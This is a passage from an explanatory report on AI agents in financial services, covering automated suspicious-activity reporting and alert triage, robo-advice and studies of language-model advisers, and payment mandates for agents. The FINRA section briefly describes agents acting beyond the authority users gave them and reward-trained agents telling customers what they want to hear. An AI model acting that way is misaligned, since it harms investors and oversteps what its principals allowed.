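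Under the same proposal, each institution's compliance officer would have to be in the United States and accessible to regulators (McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*). That officer coordinates and monitors day-to-day compliance, which is different from deciding on each report. The rules were still proposals in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether they would make supervision smarter or weaker. A final rule would normally not apply for another 12 months. FinCEN has delayed investment advisers' SAR duties until January 1, 2028.

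### The bank that asked to skip the investigation

An unnamed bank asked its regulator, the OCC, whether software could file some structuring reports without any investigation by a person. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) allowed this under the OCC's own rules for a narrow group of cases. The bank planned to use a fixed set of structuring alerts on US consumer accounts. Software would fill in the form and write the narrative from stored data, such as the customer's name, accounts and employment, and a list of the cash transactions.

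An alert would go to an investigator instead of being reported automatically if there was an earlier SAR on the same customer, if the alert was for anything other than structuring, or if there was a wire to or from a high-risk country at around the same time. After a report was filed, a person would review both the old and the new transactions if the police made a request or any new alert came within 90 days. Staff would also check a sample of the automatic reports by hand and file corrections where something was missing.

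The OCC reasoned that the law requires some diligence before a bank files a report, but that the amount depends on the kind of crime. A run of cash transactions just under the reporting threshold can be an objective reason for suspicion. When activity merely looks odd for a particular customer, the bank must first examine the activity's background and possible purposes, and the OCC thought a person might have to do that.

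The OCC gave permission but refused to promise that it wouldn't penalise the bank for mistakes during the trial. It also left FinCEN to decide whether the automatic reports met FinCEN's parallel rules and whether they qualified for the protection against lawsuits. FinCEN's 2025 guidance preserves the letter in a footnote but settles neither question.

A computer may treat a pattern of deposits as grounds for a report under the letter, but amounts close to $10,000 are not enough to make a report compulsory under the later guidance. As a result, a bank with this system could report the café owner automatically, while a bank without it might lawfully decide not to.

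In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress told the Treasury to set up automated filing for "noncomplex" suspicious activity reports (SARs) and to consider structuring when it sets the standards. In 2022 the OCC gave itself the power to exempt banks with innovative systems from its own SAR rules, but the banks still needed a separate exemption from FinCEN, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022). The ABA Banking Journal also reported that a Treasury official has since told bankers the department was exploring ways to streamline SARs, including the form itself.

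### The nominated officer and the new EU rules

Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 and Money Laundering Regulations 2017, most regulated firms must appoint a nominated officer to decide whether to report a customer. An employee who suspects money laundering reports it to the officer, who must consider the report alongside other relevant information the firm holds. If the officer finds knowledge or suspicion of laundering, or reasonable grounds for either, the officer must tell the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. Failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

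The threshold for suspicion in English law is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that to suspect something, a person must think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. Because suspicion is still something a person thinks, an agent can assemble the café's records and recommend a report, but the officer has to form a view about the records.

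However, if an agent closes an alert at triage, no employee makes an internal report and the officer never gets to judge the case. The law also applies to people who had reasonable grounds for suspicion but failed to notice, though it is less clear how this works when only software has processed the facts. If a UK bank wants the officer's judgement to determine which cases it reports, it has to let the officer set and check the rules for closing alerts.

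The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, makes a firm's compliance officer responsible for reporting suspicions to the national financial intelligence unit. It also expressly allows automated decisions, including those made by AI. A person must play a meaningful part in decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to change how closely the firm checks them. That list doesn't include decisions to report. Customers can normally ask for an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, but not in relation to a report.

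| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for reporting? | The bank, which must have a compliance officer | The firm, and the nominated officer personally | The firm and its compliance officer |
| Must a person decide to report? | Not as a general rule, though complex cases may need manual review | Yes, once an internal report reaches the officer | No express requirement beyond the officer's responsibility |
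| Must a person decide to close an alert? | No express requirement | Not if the alert never reaches the officer | No express requirement |

The EU rules therefore require a person to be involved in decisions that a customer can discover and dispute, but not in the decision to report a customer, which stays secret. That secrecy is a reason for the bank to take more care, because nobody outside the bank can.

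### Why a report can't be taken back

Hsu and colleagues rate regulatory filings as irreversible and as having legal effect. US law directs the Treasury's designated recipient to pass reports on to law enforcement, supervisors or intelligence agencies where appropriate. A bank can correct a wrong name or amount by filing an amended report, but by then an investigator may already have acted on the original.

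Banks tend to learn of other mistakes because the victim complains. A shopper phones about a declined card, and a rejected borrower disputes the income on the form. The café owner would know better than anyone whether she had three good days in one week, but she won't see the report and so can't correct it. If an agent filed a hundred mistaken reports, the bank might receive no complaints and would have to find the mistakes itself.

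A report can also change how the bank treats a customer later. At the bank that wrote to the OCC, one suspicious activity report took a customer out of the automated process and sent later structuring alerts to an investigator. Someone who later reads the file may see a history of suspicion, although nobody looked into the first suspicion. The bank may freeze or close the account partly because of that first report.

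### Closing an alert is also a decision

Most alerts end without a report, so an agent that sorts them will mostly close them. The bank can reopen a closed case, but a closed file rarely gives anyone a reason to look again. The financial-crime agent that Hsu and colleagues describe is not allowed to close anything, but their market-abuse agent is allowed to close low-scoring alerts.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 deserve a report. Its agent wrongly closes 2% of those 500, correctly closes 90% of the other 9,500, and passes the remaining alerts to an analyst.

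| | Deserves a report | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes the alert | 10 | 8,550 | 8,560 |
| Agent passes it to an analyst | 490 | 950 | 1,440 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The analysts now have 1,440 alerts to read instead of 10,000. In return, ten reports a month, or 120 a year, go unfiled.

A manager would struggle to notice when the agent wrongly closes an alert. Only one in 856 closed alerts is a mistake, so someone who rereads 200 of them at random has a 79% chance of finding nothing wrong. The agent's overall accuracy doesn't help either. It handles 90.4% of alerts correctly, but software that closed every alert would be right 95% of the time and would never report anybody. Consistency alone is also a poor reason to trust an agent with alerts, because Han found that a system handling credit applications can give perfectly consistent results after it has lost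 the ability to tell one case from another.

Whether ten missed reports are too many depends partly on how many the analysts would have missed without the agent. If they would have wrongly closed 4% of the cases, they would have missed 20, twice as many as the agent. A bank that requires the agent to be perfect will reject it even when it makes fewer mistakes than the analysts.

An agent's mistakes are more likely than analysts' to be correlated. If ten cases an agent misses all involve money passing through car washes, a criminal who notices can send more money through them. The error rate is then a poor guide to how much money goes unreported. An agent therefore needs a limit on the kinds of alert it can close, as well as an acceptable average error rate.

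Whether misses share a cause may soon matter to US regulators too. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Ten misses with a single cause are easier to call systemic than ten unrelated ones.

US banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report, so they could lawfully let an agent close alerts and keep almost no record of why. This rule made some sense when an analyst had to type each explanation, but an agent can save the records it used and its stated reasons with very little extra work. Without this information, the bank can't find every alert that one fault affected.

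### Too many reports

A bank can miss fewer crimes by reporting more people, and legal incentives push it to do so. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in its 2023 financial year, or around 12,600 a day. Many institutions file thousands or tens of thousands a year, according to LexBlog.

Evidence on how many reports authorities use is old and incomplete. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the previous year. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. In 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further.

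The American figure probably understates how much the reports are used. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and the institute's members had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful. Reports can also be valuable together. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN used 33,904 of them in September 2026 to identify about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity linked to digital-asset investment scams. Many of those reports may not have led to separate investigations, but each added to the total.

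That argument supports consistent and accurate reports more than it supports filing more of them. If the bank in the example let the agent file reports on all 1,440 alerts that it now passes to analysts, the bank would save the analysts' time but report 950 people a month who didn't deserve it. It would still miss the same ten reports, because the agent closed those alerts earlier. To catch them, the bank would have to make the agent close fewer alerts and pay more people to read the extra ones.

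### Testing the triage and the draft

Rereading a random sample of the alerts an agent closed is inefficient because few of them were closed by mistake. Staff can test the agent better by giving it 500 past alerts that led to reports, mixed with ordinary ones. An agent with a 2% miss rate will close about ten of the 500, and staff can then check whether those ten have anything in common.

Past decisions are an imperfect standard, though. If the bank's analysts never recognised a certain scheme, the test will count the agent as correct when it misses that scheme too. The bank should therefore add cases it learned about in other ways, such as from a fraud victim or a police request. It should also run the analysts' old process on the same cases, so that it can compare the agent's error rate with the human one.

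An agent's drafts need to be tested separately from its recommendations, because it can recommend the right outcome and still write something untrue. If 1% of the 490 justified reports contain an invented detail, the bank gives the authorities about five false statements a month. Ordinary software can compare the amounts, dates and account numbers in a draft with the bank's records. It can't check a claim such as "the customer has no legitimate reason for these deposits", so an analyst has to ask what evidence supports it.

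The software that the OCC considered had less room for error because it filled a fixed form from known fields. It included a free-text explanation only when a branch employee had raised the alert and written one. A language model can write a more readable account and notice links between transactions, but it can also state a motive that nobody has established. As with a credit refusal, rerunning the agent later may not show why it escalated the case. If the police ask about the café owner a year later, the bank will need the deposit slips and her answers more than another copy of the agent's opinion.

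### Should simple reports file themselves?

Structuring is the best candidate for automatic filing. The facts are mostly dates and amounts, which software handles well. Automatic reports arrive sooner and in the same format, with every transaction attached. Investigators can spend their time on shell companies and trafficking instead of listing deposits. The OCC accepted these advantages, and a bank can keep most of them if it excludes complicated cases from automatic filing.

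The main argument against automatic filing is that a suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation. Software can establish that the café owner made three deposits below $10,000, but whether they count as structuring depends on why she made them. Perhaps her insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, so she goes to the bank before she reaches that sum. An investigator could find this out with one question. Automatic filing would secretly report her before anyone asked, and probably nobody would ask afterward.

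Skipping the investigation can also help the guilty. A person who looks into small cash deposits may discover that the same customer controls six other accounts. Without that review, the bank could file an accurate report on time but leave out the more serious parts of the crime. The OCC acknowledged that any automatic filing could miss suspicious activity that a fuller review would have found.

These arguments support a narrow use of automatic filing, with fixed rules, a short list of eligible cases and regular manual checks. This doesn't need a language-model agent to make the decision, and the OCC's 2019 permission was not for one. An agent could help by reading each case before the report is filed. It could compare the café's deposits with earlier years, look for linked accounts, and send anything that doesn't fit to an investigator. The bank would let it remove reports from the automatic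 queue but not add them, and a person would decide what to do with each removed case. If the agent were wrong about the café, an analyst would lose half an hour and the owner might get a phone call about her cash.

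## Can an agent advise a retail investor?

Automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, have managed ordinary people's investments since about 2010 without a person approving each trade, and the US, the EU and the UK all allow this. They choose among a few portfolios that people checked beforehand. An agent built on a language model can recommend almost anything, so its customers need some other protection from bad advice.

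### Information, recommendation and discretion

A firm can help a retail investor (a member of the public investing their own money) in three ways that the law treats differently. It can give general information, such as how investments work or what a fund charges. It can make a personal recommendation that a particular customer buy, sell or keep a particular investment. Or it can have discretion to trade, which means it buys and sells under an agreement the customer signed earlier, and the customer hears about each trade afterwards.

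EU law treats a recommendation as personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. Adding "this is not advice" is unlikely to change that. Unlike a leaflet about bond funds, a conversation can become personal within a minute. For example, a customer might ask what a bond fund is, mention that she is 67, and then ask whether she should sell hers. If the agent answers the last question directly, the firm has probably given her a personal recommendation.

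### Mistakes that take years to show

A firm can withdraw a bad recommendation until the customer acts on it, but it may not discover the mistake for years. A portfolio that is too risky can look excellent until the market falls, and one with excessive fees may still grow every year.

Suppose a flaw in an agent's advice costs customers 1 percentage point of return a year. In a typical year, luck moves their results about 5 points above or below those of a sound portfolio. An analyst would need about (2 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 100 years of results to be reasonably sure that the shortfall isn't just bad luck.

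Having more customers barely helps a firm detect bad advice from investment results if the agent gave them all the same portfolio, because their returns rise and fall together. But a flaw that costs each customer 1% a year would cost 100,000 customers with $50,000 each a total of $50 million a year. The firm therefore can't wait for results and has to check the advice when the agent gives it, against the customer's circumstances and what similar funds charge.

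One advantage of uniform advice is that once the firm finds a fault in it, the firm can search its records to identify every affected customer. Human advisers are likely to make different mistakes from one another, and their notes may not show which customers to compensate.

### What the firm owes the customer

A US investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must serve their best interest and not put its own first. It has to understand a client's goals before advising, and monitor the investments if the relationship is ongoing. It must also disclose conflicts of interest clearly enough for the client to give informed consent.

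Regulation Best Interest requires US brokers, who often earn money from transactions, to use reasonable care, disclose important facts and deal with conflicts of interest when they make recommendations to retail customers. The duty applies at the time of the recommendation and generally doesn't require the broker to watch the account afterwards. If a broker's AI agent gives sound advice in January that no longer suits the customer by June, the broker may have no duty to tell her.

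Before recommending an investment, EU firms must assess whether it suits the customer, based on the customer's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk. A firm that can't get this information may not make the recommendation. If it suggests replacing one investment with another, it must also establish that the benefits outweigh the costs. The rules expressly keep the firm responsible when software does all or part of the assessment.

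The UK has similar suitability rules for full advice, and in April 2026 it added a lighter service called targeted support. Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules* (2026) places the service between generic guidance and individualised advice. Firms with permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can make suggestions designed for groups of consumers who share characteristics, according to the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025). For example, a bank might suggest a diversified fund to customers who have kept large sums in cash for years and have no expensive debts.

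Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) reported that a firm offering targeted support needs reasonable grounds to expect that the customer will be better off with it than without it. The support is one-off, and the firm must label it as targeted support when offering a ready-made suggestion, according to JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support*.

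Targeted support suits an agent because staff can write and test each suggestion before the agent matches customers to it. But customers tell a chatbot more than they would enter on a form. If a customer mentions that he is about to lose his job, the suggestion for his group may no longer make sense. The agent should then refer him to someone who can give full advice rather than improvise its own suggestion.

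None of these duties generally requires a person to approve each recommendation.

### How automated advisers stay within limits

A typical automated adviser starts with a questionnaire about the customer's age, income, savings, goals and likely reaction to a fall in the market. Software turns the answers into a risk score and uses it to choose a model portfolio, such as 60% stocks and 40% bonds. The firm's investment staff design the portfolios and set a rule for rebalancing, which means restoring the original mix when prices have shifted it. If stocks reach 66% of a $100,000 account, for instance, the software sells $6,000 of them and buys bonds.

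This software trades without prior approval, which gives it the freedom of a T4 system. Its main limit is that it has few options to choose from. A firm with ten model portfolios, for example, can have a person examine all ten before any customer gets one.

US rules have a category of internet adviser whose advice to clients must come from software on its website, and whose staff may not add to that advice.

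The software's weak point is its questionnaire. If the questionnaire doesn't cover debts, the software may recommend a stock fund to someone who is paying 25% interest on a credit card. A firm could use a language model to ask about debts, detect conflicting answers and explain why the question matters. As in lending, the firm could let an agent gather the facts and leave the choice to fixed rules. The agent could still record an answer wrongly, so the customer should check the recorded facts before the rules run.

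### What regulators punished

The main US cases against automated advisers concern what the firms promised and how they designed their products.

| Year | Firm | What the SEC found | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wealthfront | It said it would monitor accounts for trades that could cancel a tax benefit, but didn't. Such trades occurred in at least 31% of accounts in its tax-saving programme | $250,000 |
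| 2018 | Hedgeable | It published misleading performance figures based on fewer than 4% of its client accounts | $80,000 |
| 2022 | Three Schwab subsidiaries | They didn't tell clients that the cash in their portfolios would reduce returns under most market conditions | $187 million |
| 2023 | Betterment | It misdescribed its tax-saving service, and problems including coding errors cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in possible tax benefits | $9 million |

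Schwab advertised its automated service as having no advisory or hidden fees. From March 2015 to November 2018, the service held between 6% and 29.4% of client assets in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab's own data showed that holding this cash would usually make clients less money for the same amount of risk.

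The subsidiaries settled without admitting or denying the findings. They paid about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. In a statement published in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), Schwab defended the product as a way for investors to avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some cash.

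Keeping part of a client's money in cash can be a fair bargain if the client knows what it costs. Suppose a client invests $100,000 for 20 years, with investments returning 6% a year and cash returning 1%. Keeping 10% in cash lowers the annual return from 6% to 5.5%, leaving the client with about $292,000 instead of $321,000. Many automated advisers charge around 0.25% a year, about half what holding this cash costs.

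A person reviewing each of Schwab's trades would have approved it because it matched the model portfolio. The SEC objected to how Schwab chose the amount of cash and what it told clients, so human review would have been useful at the design level. An agent that writes a new recommendation for each client would be harder to review this way, because a preference for the firm's own products could appear in thousands of slightly different conversations.

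### FINRA and the SEC on AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, published its 2026 oversight report on December 9, 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time.

FINRA's *GenAI* section warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them. Auditors may struggle to trace decisions that take many steps, and a general-purpose agent may lack the necessary industry knowledge. FINRA also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. For instance, a firm that trained an agent to earn high customer ratings might get one that tells customers what they want to hear.

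FINRA suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to record an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. It doesn't require human approval of every recommendation. Its existing rules still apply, including the duty to maintain a reasonable system of supervision.

In a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert listed six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. One type analyses markets and executes trades. None is specifically for personal advice, though a conversational agent could end up giving it.

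The SEC also relies on existing duties in its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which it announced in October (SEC, 2026). According to Randall (2026), in *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask*, examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI fits their fiduciary, compliance and supervisory duties, but the priorities create no new rules. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that the document uses the term "super intelligence" because a September executive order required agencies to call AI that. The term doesn't refer to a more powerful kind of system.

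The SEC's 2025 examination priorities already covered automated advice and the accuracy of firms' claims about AI, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Releases Its 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025). In 2024, two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

The SEC has been more open to letting agents explain information to investors than to making new rules for agents that give advice. In February 2026 the director of its investment management division said that firms could one day use agents to talk to retail investors about fund disclosures (Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats*). In October the director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). The SEC proposed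 in 2023 to make firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that guides investors, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### When customers bring their own agent

While large banks were restricting outside agents, the broker Robinhood allowed them. In May 2026 it began letting customers connect third-party AI agents that can trade shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). The agent can use only money the customer has put in a separate account (The Deep Dive's *Robinhood Markets Gives AI Agents Authority to Execute Trades, Make Purchases* (2026)).

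The separate account limits how much the agent can lose. It doesn't make the trades suitable, and a customer could still deposit most of their savings. The customer has also let the agent trade at its own discretion, and it isn't clear that this gives them an adviser who owes them a fiduciary duty.

Foster and Sherman (2026), with five other House Democrats, sent the SEC 13 questions about such services in June. They noted that the services' disclosures disclaim any supervision or auditing of the agents and any guarantee that their output is suitable. Among other things, they asked whether using an outside agent reduces the broker's duties and when an agent's developer must register as an adviser. Until someone settles those questions, a customer who loses money may find that neither the broker nor the developer accepts responsibility for the advice.

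### Experiments with language models as advisers

Language models can often build a sensible portfolio when given clear facts. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles. The profiles varied in risk tolerance, home country, gender, experience and interest in sustainable investing. The models generally adjusted the amount of risk to the investor, and the portfolios' past performance was similar to that of professionally managed ones. Larger models responded better to investors' circumstances. Some models favoured the investor's home country, a common human bias, but the researchers found no evidence of discrimination by gender.

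A model's investment advice can look better than it is when tested on past years, because its training data may show which companies did well. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) instead examined the risks in the portfolios that models recommended. Across four studies, the models' advice increased all five risks measured: concentration in particular countries, concentration in particular industries, trend chasing, use of actively managed investments, and higher costs. Attempts to correct the biases helped only partly.

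Models are also biased toward particular products. For *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 567,000 test samples covering stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies, savings and whole portfolios. They found systematic biases toward certain products, including well-known shares such as Apple's, and these biases persisted after the researchers tried to remove them. Such a bias can exist without anyone paying for it, so a firm that checks only for commissions would miss it. If millions of people used the same model, the bias could send a lot of money to the same few companies.

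Real customers don't arrive with a complete profile, so an adviser has to find out what they want. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 64 people talked to language-model advisers. The models often matched human advisers at finding out what people wanted, but had trouble when those wishes conflicted. When a model misunderstood someone, its advice had little effect or steered them towards unsuitable investments.

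The participants couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad. They were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser and trusted it more, even though it gave worse advice. The study was small, and participants weren't risking their life savings. Still, it suggests that firms shouldn't use satisfaction scores to judge an agent's advice, or treat a customer's approval as proof that the advice is suitable.

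Evidence on consistency is weaker. According to Randall, DeepVest reported that general-purpose AI tools fell short on about 85% of real investment tasks, and a separate study found that several tools gave different answers to identical prompts in different sessions. DeepVest sells an AI platform to advisers, so it benefits from making its competitors look unreliable. But a firm can easily test consistency itself by giving the agent the same customer's details 50 times and counting how many different portfolios it recommends.

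All these experiments used models older than the leading ones of late 2026. Better models should make fewer arithmetic errors and follow instructions more closely. But their advice may still not account for a debt the customer forgot to mention, and it may be even more persuasive when it is wrong.

### Compared with what?

Human advisers have biases too. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained actors to advisers in the Boston area. The advisers often encouraged clients to chase past returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a low-fee, diversified portfolio. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers made similar mistakes with their own money. Many of them evidently believed their bad advice, so disclosing commissions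 wouldn't have fixed the advice.

Many people don't have a human adviser to compare with the agent. The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve around 23 million people in the UK. Cost is part of the reason. An adviser who charges 1% a year earns $200 from a customer with $20,000, which doesn't pay for much of a professional's time. An automated service that charges 0.25% earns $50, which can be enough if no person works on the account.

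*FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026* (Baxter, 2025) says targeted support may reach at least 18 million people within a decade. In a Credit One Bank survey reported by Money, more than one in three millennials had already sought financial advice from an AI tool. If regulated firms don't offer agents, some of these people will use a general chatbot from a company that has accepted no duty towards them.

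Suppose someone has $20,000 to invest for 20 years. The figures below are invented.

| What the customer does | Result after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Leaves it in cash at 2% | $29,700 |
| Follows flawed advice and earns 4% | $43,800 |
| Follows sound advice and earns 5% | $53,100 |
| Loses 60% on a speculative share in the first year, then earns 5% | $20,200 |

For this customer, mediocre advice is much better than none. Even if one customer in ten suffered the 60% loss and the rest earned 4%, the group would average about $41,500, well above cash. But one in ten would still lose most of their savings. A firm can avoid that outcome and keep most of the benefit by barring the agent from recommending single shares, borrowing to invest or anything else outside a list of diversified funds.

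The advice gap is a good reason to let agents give simple advice to people who would otherwise leave their money in cash for decades, but a weaker reason to let agents advise people who already have a sound portfolio or will soon need the money.

### A retiree and one fund

A 67-year-old American has $400,000 in several funds, half in stocks and half in bonds. She withdraws $20,000 a year to live on. She asks her broker's AI agent whether to move everything into a single fund that gained 14% last year.

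The agent can learn very little from the number of funds. A single fund can hold thousands of stocks and bonds from around the world, and might suit her well. But this one holds only technology shares and charges 0.9% a year, compared with 0.2% for her current funds.

If she sells, she realises a taxable gain of $100,000 and owes $15,000 in tax at 15%. Selling the new fund next month wouldn't get that money back. The new fund also charges her about $2,700 more in the first year. If she then withdraws $20,000 and technology shares fall 35%, she has about $237,000 left. With her old funds she would have about $313,500 after the same fall in stocks, assuming the bonds held their value. Someone aged 35 could wait for a recovery, but she has to keep selling to pay her bills.

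| Agent's authority | What it could do for her | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Give information | Show the fund's holdings and charges, and calculate the tax | She decides, or asks for advice |
| Prepare advice | Ask about her spending, other income and health, then draft a recommendation | An adviser checks the facts with her and makes the recommendation |
| Recommend | Recommend one of a few portfolios that the firm has tested for retirees | Staff design the portfolios and take cases that don't fit |
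| Trade with her approval | Show the tax and cost of each sale, then place the orders she confirms | She approves, and an adviser reviews large switches first |
| Trade at its discretion | Keep the agreed mix of stocks and bonds and sell enough each month to pay her | Staff set limits, and an adviser agrees any change of strategy with her |

The broker could safely let the agent give the investor information and prepare the advice. A human adviser should make the recommendation, because the switch would affect nearly all her savings and trigger tax she can't undo. Her approval is not enough protection, since she was already keen on the fund when she asked. Once she and the adviser have agreed on a portfolio, the agent could rebalance it by itself, within limits on trade size and the resulting tax.

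If no adviser is available, the agent can still recommend that she leave the portfolio alone until she speaks to one. Waiting two weeks could cost her some of the fund's gains, but it would avoid the tax.

The agent should also ask the investor who suggested the fund. If it was a man who phoned her last week, the broker should call her before anyone places an order.

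## When may an agent move a customer's money?

A customer who pays a dishonest shop $100 by card can usually get the money back. If she sends the same $100 by instant payment, the shop has it within seconds and her bank can only ask for its return. Whether an agent can safely pay for her therefore depends on the payment system as well as the amount. It also depends on what she authorised, because US law assigns most losses on that basis.

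### Which payments can someone undo?

A payment is final once neither the payer nor the payer's bank can take it back without the recipient's agreement. The table shows US rules unless otherwise noted.

| Payment | Who can reverse it | Within what time |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The cardholder's bank, by a chargeback that takes the money back from the seller | Often 120 days under card-network rules; by law, a credit-card holder has 60 days from the statement to dispute an error |
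| Bank debit, in which the payee pulls money from the account | The customer's bank | About 60 days if the customer didn't authorise it; in the euro area, eight weeks for any reason |
| Wire | The sender's bank, until the next bank accepts the order; after that, usually only with the other side's agreement | Often minutes |
| Instant payment | The recipient, who may refuse | Final within seconds |
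| Blockchain transfer | The recipient, who may be anonymous | Final within seconds on some networks, about an hour on others |

A bank can also refund a customer for a payment it can't reverse, as UK banks must for many scams. If the refund is prompt, it serves the customer as well as a reversal would.

Final payments are useful to sellers, who can ship goods without worrying about a dispute months later. Card networks let customers dispute payments and fund such protections with fees on sellers, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for retail banks. The paper warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments through newer systems that lack those protections, such as ones that use stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar).

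Suppose a shop offers 2% off a $100 purchase for paying by stablecoin. The customer gains $2 but gives up the right to recover $100. The discount is worth taking only if she has less than a 2% chance of needing that right. With an unknown shop, the chance may well be higher. An agent told to find the best price has no reason to do this calculation, so the customer or her bank should decide in advance which payment systems it may use.

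Blockchain transfers are final, but a customer can limit the loss. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to experiment on blockchains first, because software can already control a blockchain wallet without opening a bank account. The x402 protocol, for example, lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins for data or computing. If the agent's wallet holds $20 and the agent can't refill it, the customer can lose at most $20.

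### What the customer signs

In October 2026 large US banks were finding outside agents in their customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Often the customer had given the agent a username and password. An agent with a password can do whatever the customer can do online, and the bank may not know whether the customer or the agent is making a payment.

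A customer can delegate more narrowly with a mandate, a signed electronic instruction that sets out what the agent may pay for. One might allow groceries from two named supermarkets, up to $100 a payment and $500 a month, until December 31. A payment system can check the amount, the payee and the date. The purpose is harder to check, because supermarkets also sell gift cards, which fraudsters like for their easy resale. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an agent told to buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. Software can enforce the $500 limit, but the payment doesn't show whether the laptop was the best one.

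Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard published in September 2025, gives customers two ways to authorise an agent's purchase. If the customer is present, the seller signs a list of the items and the total price, and the customer then signs the same list. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the signatures no longer match. If the customer is away, she signs her conditions beforehand and the agent puts together the order later. In both cases, a separate record shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

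A customer can sign a list of specific items and prices, or she can sign a budget. If she later disputes a pair of shoes, the signed list shows that she agreed to buy those shoes at that price, while a signed budget shows only that she agreed to some shoes for less than $100.

Under EU law, when a payment goes through the seller, as card payments do, a customer who didn't approve an exact amount can claim a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. EU rules also generally require a customer who pays online to confirm the specific amount and payee. Approving a budget for unknown shops fits that requirement poorly, so an agent in the EU may have to ask for her approval more often.

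Card networks are building their own versions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses cryptographic signatures to show a merchant that an agent is genuine, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments* (2025). But a genuine agent can still buy something the customer did not ask for. At a banking conference in November 2026, panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see only what the agent spent (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). American Express's programme for agents goes further by recording the cardholder's intent in a structured form, along with spending limits and preferred merchants, and by extending purchase protection to what agents buy, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

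Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, propose dividing the work into three layers. A language model interprets what the customer wants, fixed rules check the payment against her mandate, and the ordinary payment system settles it. They see the main danger in letting probabilistic models make irreversible payments without proper controls, not in the models themselves. Their design limits what an agent can spend by mistake, but a wrong payment that fits the mandate will pass every check.

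### Authorised or unauthorised?

Under US law, a customer's liability for a transfer from her bank account depends first on whether she authorised it. If she didn't, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E cap her loss at $50 when she reports the problem within two business days of discovering it, and at $500 when she takes longer but reports it within 60 days of her statement. After those 60 days, there is no cap on further losses. If a transfer is disputed, the bank has to prove that she authorised it. For credit cards the legal cap is $50, and the card networks normally charge the customer nothing.

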